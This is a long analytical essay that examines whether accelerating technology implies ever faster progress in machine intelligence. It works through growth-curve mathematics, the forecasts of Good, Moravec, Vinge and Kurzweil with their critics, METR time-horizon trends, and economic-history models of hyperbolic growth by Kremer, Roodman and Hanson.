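# Whether accelerating technology implies ever faster progress in machine intelligence

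## What would it mean for machine intelligence to arrive at an accelerating pace?

Machine intelligence, or artificial intelligence (AI), is the ability of computer systems to do things that people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, writing software or translating a letter. For decades some mathematicians and engineers have held that such systems will appear and improve faster and faster, because technology in general does. The best-known version of this idea is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a related idea, an "intelligence explosion". He argued that a machine better than every human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a successor better than itself.

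Written out, the argument from technology is short:

1. Technology improves at a rising rate.
2. Machine intelligence is a technology, and the process that drives technology at large drives it too.
3. Therefore machine intelligence will emerge ever faster.

Premise 1 is a historical claim that depends on whether technology as a whole has been accelerating. The argument relies on Premise 2 more than the premise's wording suggests. Average progress across technologies can speed up while some of them improve slowly, so acceleration in technology at large implies nothing about AI unless something links the two. The obvious candidates are computer chips and money, so it matters whether faster chips and more spending make AI improve faster.

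We can also check the conclusion directly by measuring how fast AI systems have improved and judging whether any speed-up is likely to last. Good's mechanism could make the conclusion true even if both premises were false. If AI systems came to do AI research, they might keep AI progress accelerating even if the rest of technology stopped improving. So even to someone who rejects the argument above, it matters whether AI already speeds up AI research and whether that research would then run into diminishing returns.

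Most of the evidence concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote, as in older programs. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but has long since ceased to be one.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and a developer can buy more of it. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part.

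A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from different years are comparable. But most benchmarks have a maximum score of 100%, so they stop being useful once the best models solve nearly every task.

### Four things that can speed up

"Ever faster" can refer to the number of new systems per year, the rate of gain in capability, the time between milestones, or the effects on the world. Progress can easily accelerate by one of these measures without accelerating by the others.

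The number of new systems released each year depends partly on companies' commercial habits. Suppose a company improves its best model by the same amount every year, but publishes the improvements once a year at first, then every six months, then every month. Its releases per year rise from one to two to twelve, while its models' capability improves at the same rate as before.

Milestones can mislead in a similar way. If a capability score rises by a steady 10 points a year and observers choose 100, 120, 135, 145 and 150 points as their milestones, the waits between them are 24, 18, 12 and 6 months. Someone who tracked just the milestones would see progress accelerate, but only because the observers had set them closer and closer together.

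AI's effects on the world can jump even when its capability improves smoothly. Freedom to Tinker (2018), a Princeton blog on technology policy, describes a simple model of a single task in which AI creates most of its value during the brief interval after it passes human performance, and the value hardly changes before or after. A better solution to one task may help with others, so this simple model probably understates the gain. Test scores can also rise faster than practical use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in methods, which benchmarks measure, from progress in applications, which they mostly don't. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam emphasizes subject knowledge and neglects a lawyer's practical skills, so the result is little evidence of how well GPT-4 could practise law.

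The claim that AI is accelerating is therefore incomplete unless the person making it specifies what is accelerating. How fast capability improves matters most for the argument above, because release schedules and milestone lists depend on human choices, and the effects of AI depend on who adopts the systems and for what.

### The shapes of growth

Let A(t) be the level of some quantity at time t, A₀ its level at the start, and k a positive constant. The table gives one formula for each kind of growth. Superexponential growth includes many different curves, and the table shows a simple one.

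| Growth | Rate of change | Level at time t | Time needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | k | A₀ + kt | Lengthens |
| Exponential | kA | A₀e^(kt) | Constant |
| Superexponential (example) | ktA | A₀e^(kt²/2) | Shrinks |
| Hyperbolic (simplest case) | kA² | A₀/(1 − t/S), where S = 1/(kA₀) | Shrinks to zero at date S |
| S-curve (logistic) | kA(1 − A/K) | K/(1 + ce^(−kt)), where c = K/A₀ − 1 | Lengthens until no doubling is left |

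Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth adds the same percentage, so its doubling time, T = ln 2/k for a continuous growth rate k, never changes. As the computer scientist Ed Felten points out in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a quantity growing at 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, whatever its size. The word "accelerating" is therefore ambiguous. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year's gain exceeds the last, but not in percentage terms.

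In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, gives the example of a measure whose monthly growth rate climbs from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on. The measure then grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This curve eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth is a more extreme kind of superexponential growth, because its formula reaches infinity at a definite date, S. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, which is the source of the popular term "the Singularity". Many models of AI progress assume that the rate of change is proportional to some power of A. Under that assumption, all superexponential growth is hyperbolic, which Ord argues has led people to conflate the two. But if the rate of change is proportional to A log A, growth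 eventually outpaces any exponential without ever reaching infinity.

Felten wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows superexponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a comment under Felten's post that human population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano seems to be right about the long run. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic rule in the table. But Christiano also wrote that economic output has grown only about exponentially since 1950, so the historical pattern of hyperbolic growth did not continue.

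The S-curve has a ceiling, K. When A is a hundredth of K, the growth rate is still 99% of what it would be with no ceiling, and no one could distinguish the S-curve from an exponential using realistic data. The difference becomes visible only as A nears half of K, where the curve begins to flatten.

This trouble is already visible in AI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, rates each model by its time horizon, meaning how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, and METR's plot of successive models shows an exponential rise. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the data METR had then published, and the fitted curve had already begun to flatten. They offered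 the fit as a warning that the exponential forecasts are fragile, and made no rigorous forecast of their own. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a better way to choose between curves, fitting each one to part of the record and testing how well it predicts the rest.

### Why the scale matters

On an ordinary scale, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale they stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 500 to 1,000. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives

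log₂ A(t) = log₂ A₀ + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line. The logarithm rises by one unit every doubling time, for ever. Exponential growth is thus a constant rate on a logarithmic scale; superexponential growth bends upward there, and an S-curve bends downward.

Dollars and transistors can be counted, so the choice of scale only changes how their growth looks on a chart. Capability has no such natural unit, so the choice of scale can determine whether progress accelerates at all. Felten illustrates this with computer chess in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Chess players have Elo ratings, set so that a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% of the game points between them. The best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for decades, which is linear growth. But a 64% score corresponds to odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100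 Elo points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Measured by these odds, which predict exactly the same game results as the Elo ratings, the programs doubled in strength roughly every two and a half years, which is exponential growth.

Felten took Elo as the natural measure, partly because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI. Ord treats the odds as the more fundamental quantity and Elo as merely its logarithm. It is hard to see what experiment could settle which measure is more fundamental. Progress must eventually flatten on both scales, since no program can play better than perfectly.

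Current measures of AI raise the same problem. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks, the best models have improved linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. METR's time horizon, by contrast, rises exponentially. The apparent pace therefore depends on the measure. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes a trend that doubles every seven months to mean that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year". A quantity that doubles every seven months does more than triple in a year, but equating that quantity with capability is a further assumption.

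Two reasonable measures of reliability can show very different rates of progress. Suppose a system fails once in 10 tasks, a year later once in 100, and a year after that once in 1,000. The number of tasks per failure grows tenfold each year, but the success rate goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, so its yearly gain shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.9. If the system stopped failing altogether, the number of tasks per failure would become infinite, while the success rate would only reach 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per failure, so even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test.

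### Doublings that take less and less time

Suppose some measure of capability doubles every 12 months. Ten doublings take 120 months and multiply the starting level by 1,024. Now suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before: 12 months, then 10.8, then 9.72, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

12 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months

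For n = 10, the total is about 78 months, three and a half years less than under the constant rule. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 12/0.1 = 120 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into the time that ten take under the constant rule. The hundredth would last about a quarter of an hour. As a function of time, the level is A₀(1 − t/120)^(−6.58), which is a hyperbolic curve.

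*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of the near future, gave this rule substantial weight in its 2025 timelines model. The first doubling took 4.5 months, so the time horizon would become infinite 45 months after the start. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist who writes as titotal, points out that the starting level has no effect on that date. A model that could manage only tasks a nanosecond long would reach an unlimited time horizon on the same day as one that began at 15 minutes. The curve can be defended as an approximation over a short period, and the forecasters did switch to a different method once the horizon passed a threshold. That defence is fair as far as it goes, but it means that something other than the formula has to justify the 10% reduction in each doubling time.

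No real process follows the formula to its end, because every improvement takes some time to make. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Research might shorten generation times a great deal, but if they have any lower limit above zero, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite even if the gain per round keeps growing. If instead each round multiplies capability by the same factor, then once the rounds are as short as they can be, the doubling time stops shrinking and growth is exponential again, at a faster rate than before. Later still, a ceiling on capability may turn the whole path into an S-curve.

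Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes progress will actually become infinite. Their defenders claim only that a hyperbola may fit part of the path better than an exponential does, and capability could grow enormously during that part. Kurzweil, though he is associated with the word "singularity", preferred the A log A form, in which progress grows faster than any exponential but remains finite on every date.

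## How did Kurzweil and others derive machine intelligence from accelerating technology?

Good had already described an "explosion" of machines designing better machines in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He developed the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it was better than any person at all intellectual work. He argued that such a machine would start the explosion.

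Good's argument starts with a machine intelligent enough to design a better one. He did not show how engineers would build such a machine, or how much better each successor would be. If each redesign brought half the gain of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would never reach twice the first gain. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

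In *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil argues that people use the more capable methods from one stage of progress to create the next, so each stage takes less time. For example, an engineer might design a chip with software running on last year's chips. This mechanism doesn't depend on technology reaching a threshold, so it could have been operating for centuries without any machine that thinks. A long record of technology speeding up is therefore evidence for Kurzweil's mechanism but hardly any evidence for Good's, since people did the designing throughout.

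### Computing power as the clock

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the falling cost of calculation to estimate when machines would become intelligent. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. He then estimated how much computing a human mind needs, starting from the retina, whose function is unusually well understood. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

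Moravec also plotted how much computing power $1,000 bought, using data on 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. That amount rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every 12 months. At that pace, cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s.

The retina calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. A bigger assumption is that good programs will appear once the hardware is fast enough. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were already sufficient and that researchers lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his own forecast changed. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply the computing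 power in about ten years. By the end of the decade he thought it would take about 20 years. From the mid-1980s he expected it around 2020 or 2030, and in 2004 he still said about 2030. By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and lowered the price of the computer in his forecast from $10,000 to $1,000, but computing costs had fallen fast enough to offset both changes.

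The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and relied on Good's mechanism to predict what would happen afterwards.

Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if machines cannot have minds at all, hardware improvement might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. We would then have very powerful computers but no intellectual runaway.

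### Kurzweil's law and its mathematics

Kurzweil set out the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and expanded it in the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* and the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The essay treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Kurzweil argues that in both, each stage supplies better methods for the next, success attracts more resources, and when one approach reaches its limits, another replaces it.

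The essay's best-known claim is that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil estimates that the rate doubles every decade. If each decade has the rate reached at its end, the total for the century is 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, or 20,460 years. If the rate climbs smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. This difference matters much less than the lack of a unit for measuring "progress".

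The mathematical model in the 2001 essay is narrower and easier to test. It has two main quantities. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second for a given cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them. Kurzweil first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He then assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

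dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. So the feedback between computers and knowledge, which is central to the law as Kurzweil describes it, doesn't raise the percentage growth rate.

To get that, he adds a third assumption, that the money spent on computation, N, grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to spending as well as computing power:

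N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

The percentage growth rate of W is now c₁c₂N, which rises with N. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The formula printed in 2001 simplifies to a slower curve, of the form e^(t²), but *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives a true double exponential.

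The acceleration therefore depends on the growth of spending, which Kurzweil assumes rather than derives. As part of his evidence that investors were putting more into technology, he cited venture capital for high-tech companies, which grew from just over $1 billion in 1995 to about $15 billion in 1999. Those were the years of the dot-com boom, which was already collapsing when the essay appeared.

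The model also fits his own data badly. If the growth rate is proportional to N, it should rise in step with spending. On Kurzweil's figures, the growth rate roughly tripled over the twentieth century, but spending on computation must have risen vastly more, from a few tabulating and calculating machines to the 2005 appendix's estimate of about a trillion dollars a year. The obvious fix is to assume that each extra dollar buys less new knowledge, which economists call falling research productivity. The model then still produces a double exponential, though a weaker one, provided that spending keeps growing exponentially.

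The double exponential disappears if computing power has diminishing returns. Suppose that doubling computing power multiplies the rate of discovery, dW/dt, only by √2, making it proportional to N√V. Knowledge then grows roughly as t² with constant spending, and only exponentially with exponentially growing spending. A small change in the opposite direction has an equally large effect. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that the model reaches infinity at a finite date if computing power grows as the square of knowledge, because both the power of each computer and the number of computers rise with knowledge. The double exponential requires an exactly proportional relationship, and I see no evidence of one in Kurzweil's data.

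Moravec's note also shows that computing power would grow exponentially even if people added to knowledge at a steady pace without help from computers, provided each advance multiplied the effect of the others. The long record of exponential growth therefore fits equally well whether or not computers help produce new knowledge. Neither man's equations include a variable for intelligence.

### From a chart of computers to 2029 and 2045

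Kurzweil's main evidence resembles Moravec's. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought with each of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of the record. Earlier machines were electromechanical or used relays, vacuum tubes or separate transistors. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he stressed how smooth the curve is, with no visible effect from the Great Depression or either world war.

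The curve he fitted to these machines can be written as

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

He then estimated the brain's computing capacity. The essay multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The 2005 appendix uses 10¹⁶ for one brain and 10²⁶ for ten billion people together. The fitted curve reaches the level of one brain in about 2023 and that of ten billion people in about 2049. The table compares those dates with what happens if computing stops accelerating in 2000 and grows only exponentially from the curve's level in that year.

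| Growth after 2000 | One brain (10¹⁶) for $1,000 | All human brains (10²⁶) for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 2023 | 2049 |
| Doubling every 14.5 months, the curve's rate in 2000 | 2026 | 2066 |
| Doubling every two years | 2044 | 2110 |

The date for a single brain hardly depends on the double exponential, so long as the rapid growth of the late 1990s continues. It doesn't depend much on the estimate of the brain's computing power either. The appendix estimates that simulating neurons in more detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second, a thousandfold increase that moves the date only from 2023 to about 2031. The later date, on which the Singularity is based, is much more fragile than the single-brain date.

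Kurzweil predicts that in 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). The figure of a billion comes from the price of calculation. Once $1,000 buys as much calculation as all human brains perform, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. On the fitted curve this happens around 2049, or by 2045 if annual spending has grown about fortyfold by then. Either way, the prediction relabels a billion times more calculation as a billion times more intelligence, even though giving a person twice as long to work on a problem does not make them twice as intelligent.

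The 2029 date is for an AI that can do everything any human can do. Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for this, and expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. He predicted that scanners would improve exponentially until they could record every connection, at first in slices of frozen brain and by 2030 with blood-cell-sized robots travelling through the capillaries of living ones. Researchers would then copy the brain's methods. The 2029 date allows about six years after $1,000 hardware matches the brain, but nothing in the model yields that gap.

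After that, Kurzweil's account resembles Good's. He argues that a machine with human-level intelligence will necessarily surpass people, because computers are faster, have better memories and can copy a skill between machines in seconds. Scientists a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster could then improve their own minds.

### Milestones on a logarithmic scale

The other piece of evidence, described in the 2001 essay, is a timeline that starts with the origin of life. In that account, the first steps of evolution took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. Around the year 1000, a major change took a century or two, and by 2001 it took only a few years.

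The 2005 book plots these events on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. The points fall near a straight line, so the wait after each event is a roughly constant fraction of the time between that event and today.

A list of events can produce that line even if nothing in the world is accelerating. Suppose someone lists events from 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 years ago. The wait from each event to the next is half the time from the earlier event to the present, so the points form a perfect line. This only requires a habit of listing recent events more densely than old ones, which most people have because they remember recent events better and can't yet tell which of them will matter. Progress would always seem to accelerate towards the list-maker's own time, so a historian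 with the same habit in 1900 would have found it accelerating towards 1900.

Kurzweil says in his defence that he did not rely on his own list of milestones, and that lists by many authors give about the same line. One of his charts used "canonical milestones" compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis, who combined twelve other sources with a list of his own, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. This answers the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the list-makers share, and all of them wrote at about the same time.

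Modis himself drew the opposite conclusion from the milestones. He fitted an S-curve to them and estimated that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. Some twenty years after his 2002 forecast, he compared the S-curve with the exponential in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none, while the S-curve put the next at about 2033. This is some evidence against Kurzweil, but weaker than it seems, because milestones of this size are hard to recognize until long afterwards. Future historians might well count the rise of neural networks in the 2010s as one.

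### S-curves and technologies that stalled

Modis objects more broadly that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he calculates that when an S-curve has reached about 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it. Growth that has visibly begun to bend can therefore increase only by about a factor of seven before reaching its ceiling. His example is cumulative US oil production, which fitted an exponential well until 1951 and then followed an S-curve.

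But a curve that hasn't visibly begun to level off could still rise by a factor of seven or a million. Modis tries to narrow this range by arguing that a process below 10% of its final size cannot yet have a serious effect on society. Computing is a counterexample, because computers had already changed banking, science and warfare by 1980, and calculation has become many thousands of times cheaper since.

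Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one technology approaches its ceiling, engineers switch to another, and the series as a whole continues to grow exponentially. He expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips, and did not expect physical limits to matter until after the 21st century. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, replied that growth slows between successive S-curves, and that a series of small S-curves together follows a larger S-curve with its own ceiling.

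The chart of computing supports Kurzweil on the slow periods, because engineers changed technologies four times in the twentieth century without any long pause. The chart cannot show whether there is a larger ceiling, because a big S-curve looks exponential for most of its rise. Modis's own attempts to locate ceilings do not inspire much confidence. In 2005 he forecast that Internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, and stay there until poorer countries had built more infrastructure. Use passed 33% and kept rising, and by 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

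The objection that Kurzweil drew his charts from technologies that did well is harder to answer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* observes that the top speeds of aircraft and rockets rose exponentially until people reached space, and then stopped rising. Kurzweil wrote that the law "applies to all of technology", though he added that it can be measured most precisely in information technologies, such as memory, communications and DNA sequencing. If the law holds only for information technologies, stalled transport speeds are not a counterexample. But the argument then infers progress in machine intelligence from progress in computer hardware rather than in technology generally, so it depends on whether software improves as well.

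### The complexity brake

In their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that running existing software faster will not produce human-level AI, and that writing better software requires a scientific understanding of how people think. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress toward that understanding, because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more they find left to learn. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observed that a closer look at the brain reveals more and more variation among neurons. Each advance in understanding would then make the next one harder, which is the opposite of accelerating returns.

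Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had not addressed the arguments in the book. The essay already contained one answer to Allen, however. When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of the time, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. The comparison supports Kurzweil's forecast for scanning brains better than his forecast for understanding them, since biologists could read the whole genome long before they knew what most of it does. Moravec had a better reply to the complexity brake. The human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify each connection among 100 billion neurons, so much of the brain must consist of regular structures that experience then shapes. Researchers might need to understand only these structures and how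 they learn.

AI researchers have mostly made progress without first understanding the brain in detail. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an outline of the article, lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Frontier models come closest to the third. Their developers train large artificial neural networks on text and other data, and no one scanned a brain to copy its design. Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience, but AI advanced anyway. Kurzweil's favoured route did not produce today's systems either, though he had mentioned the one that did. In 2001 he also expected researchers to train large neural networks to understand language. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s, after which they could read all the world's literature.

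### How the dates have fared

In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that the road map for the 1990s and early 2000s in his first book had "worked out quite well". The predictions with dates in the 2001 essay have a more mixed record. His forecast about reading was broadly right, if a little early. He expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2010, and the fastest one passed that speed in 2013. His prediction that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year was far from correct.

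Kurzweil's most important missed prediction so far concerns the $1,000 computer, because his later dates depend on the same trend. He predicted that by 2023 it would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A graphics card at roughly that price performed about 5 × 10¹³ ordinary floating-point operations a second, some 400 times fewer. AI models can use less precise, faster arithmetic, which narrows the gap considerably but does not close it. Hardware therefore fell short of his prediction, while AI software arrived by a route he had treated as secondary. The two errors partly cancel in his date for human-level AI.

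*Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil has repeatedly given the same date, 2029, and in October 2026 it is still too early to judge his forecast. In the 2001 essay, human-level ability includes musical and artistic talent, responding appropriately to emotion, and moving through the physical world, so perfect scores on mathematics or programming tests would not be enough. No system in 2026 can do everything that any human being can do, and developers have about three more years to build one if the forecast is to come true.

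## Has technology as a whole been accelerating?

Technology as a whole is hard to measure because a better plough and a better vaccine have no common unit, so economists use stand-ins. For most of history they use population, since better tools and farming fed more people. For recent centuries they prefer gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. For modern economies they use productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Growth in world population and world product has sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years, but productivity growth in rich countries has been slower for most of the past fifty years.

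### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the standard explanation of the long speed-up. Inventing a better plough takes the same work whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. So if each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that when technology improves, the population grows until income per person is back at subsistence.

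Let p be population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is Ap^α, where α is between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A/p^(1−α). If population always grows until this is back at subsistence, then

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/(1 − α)

If each person's ideas raise technology by the same small percentage g every year, then

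growth rate of A = gp

and therefore

growth rate of p = gp/(1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so growth is hyperbolic. Under this rule, the time left before the population becomes infinite is one divided by the current growth rate. A population growing at 1% a year would become infinite in 100 years.

Kremer's figures roughly fit the rule. A million years ago there were about 125,000 people, growing by 0.0003% a year. In the 1960s there were 3 billion, growing by 2% a year. Population had risen about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold. The fit is closer after 1500, when the figures are better. From then to 1960, population rose sevenfold and its growth rate eightfold.

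Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as the Americas and Australia before Europeans arrived. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to a single history, though there were only a handful of such societies to compare.

Growth can still be hyperbolic even if ideas become harder to find. Kremer considers a version of the model, due to the economist Charles Jones, in which each advance makes the next percentage gain more difficult. In an extreme case, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population growth rate is then proportional to about p^(2/3), where p is population, so it still rises as population grows. The extra inventors more than make up for the extra difficulty, as long as better technology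 keeps increasing the population.

### Curves that reach infinity

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population since the birth of Jesus. They calculated, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which is now five weeks away.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a more careful model to world product, which he considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His figures run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in constant dollars. Leaving out the random shocks in his model, the equation is

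growth rate of y = s × y^B

where y is world product and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to y, as in Kremer's simplest model. Roodman's estimate for world product is about 0.55. He stresses, in a comment on a later critique, that any B above 0 is enough to make growth superexponential and send y to infinity at a finite date. The time remaining is 1/(B × the current growth rate), so a smaller B only delays the date.

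Roodman added random shocks to his model because wars and plagues push the economy off any smooth curve, and a setback in one century affects the next. He then simulated thousands of futures starting from 2019. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. He doesn't expect infinite output, since real innovations take time to spread. In a version of the model that includes natural resources, the boom exhausts them and output collapses. He takes this to suggest that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could grow or shrink dramatically.

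The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a few separate periods of exponential growth, none of which reaches infinity. He uses estimates of world product going back two million years. In his preferred fit, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years once they farmed, and would double every 6.3 years once industry took over completely.

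| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster's hyperbola | World population since year 1 | 13 November 2026 |
| Kremer's rule, projected from 1960 | World population | About 2010 |
| Hanson's hyperbola, fitted for comparison | World product over two million years | 2004 |
| Roodman's model | World product since 10,000 BCE | 2047 (2031 to 2063) |
| Hanson's exponential modes | World product over two million years | None |

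Two of the dates have already passed. Hanson's hyperbola also had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.7% for his preferred sequence of modes. The comparison somewhat favors the sequence of modes because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three.

### One trend or a few jumps

Which description is right matters for the argument about machine intelligence. If a single feedback has been speeding up growth since the Stone Age, there is some reason to expect growth to keep speeding up. If growth sped up only when people took up farming and then industry, the case for more acceleration rests on two events.

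In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) concluded that the early data are too poor to tell. As far as he could establish, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted Roodman's kind of equation to population before 1700, his estimate of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, which would mean no acceleration before the industrial era. Garfinkel thought a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fit the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

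An error in just one of Kremer's population estimates could reverse the early trend. He lists 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Population therefore rose 2.5-fold between year 1 and 1500. At that rate it would have risen about 450-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but the figures give only a 42-fold rise, so growth seems to have sped up. If 255 million people were alive in year 1, 50% more than Kremer lists, the later rate would imply a 30-fold rise over the earlier period. The figures would then give a 64-fold rise, so growth would seem to have slowed down. An error of that size is quite plausible, because only a few empires took censuses at the time.

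Christiano replied under Garfinkel's post that bad data for these centuries remove only one piece of evidence. He argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the record is better, and that a continuous trend needs fewer assumptions than three joined exponentials. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. Even for 1500 to 1800, the world totals are partly guesswork, and some of the population growth probably came from potatoes and maize brought from the Americas. Garfinkel did not claim that his own account was much more plausible than a noisy hyperbola.

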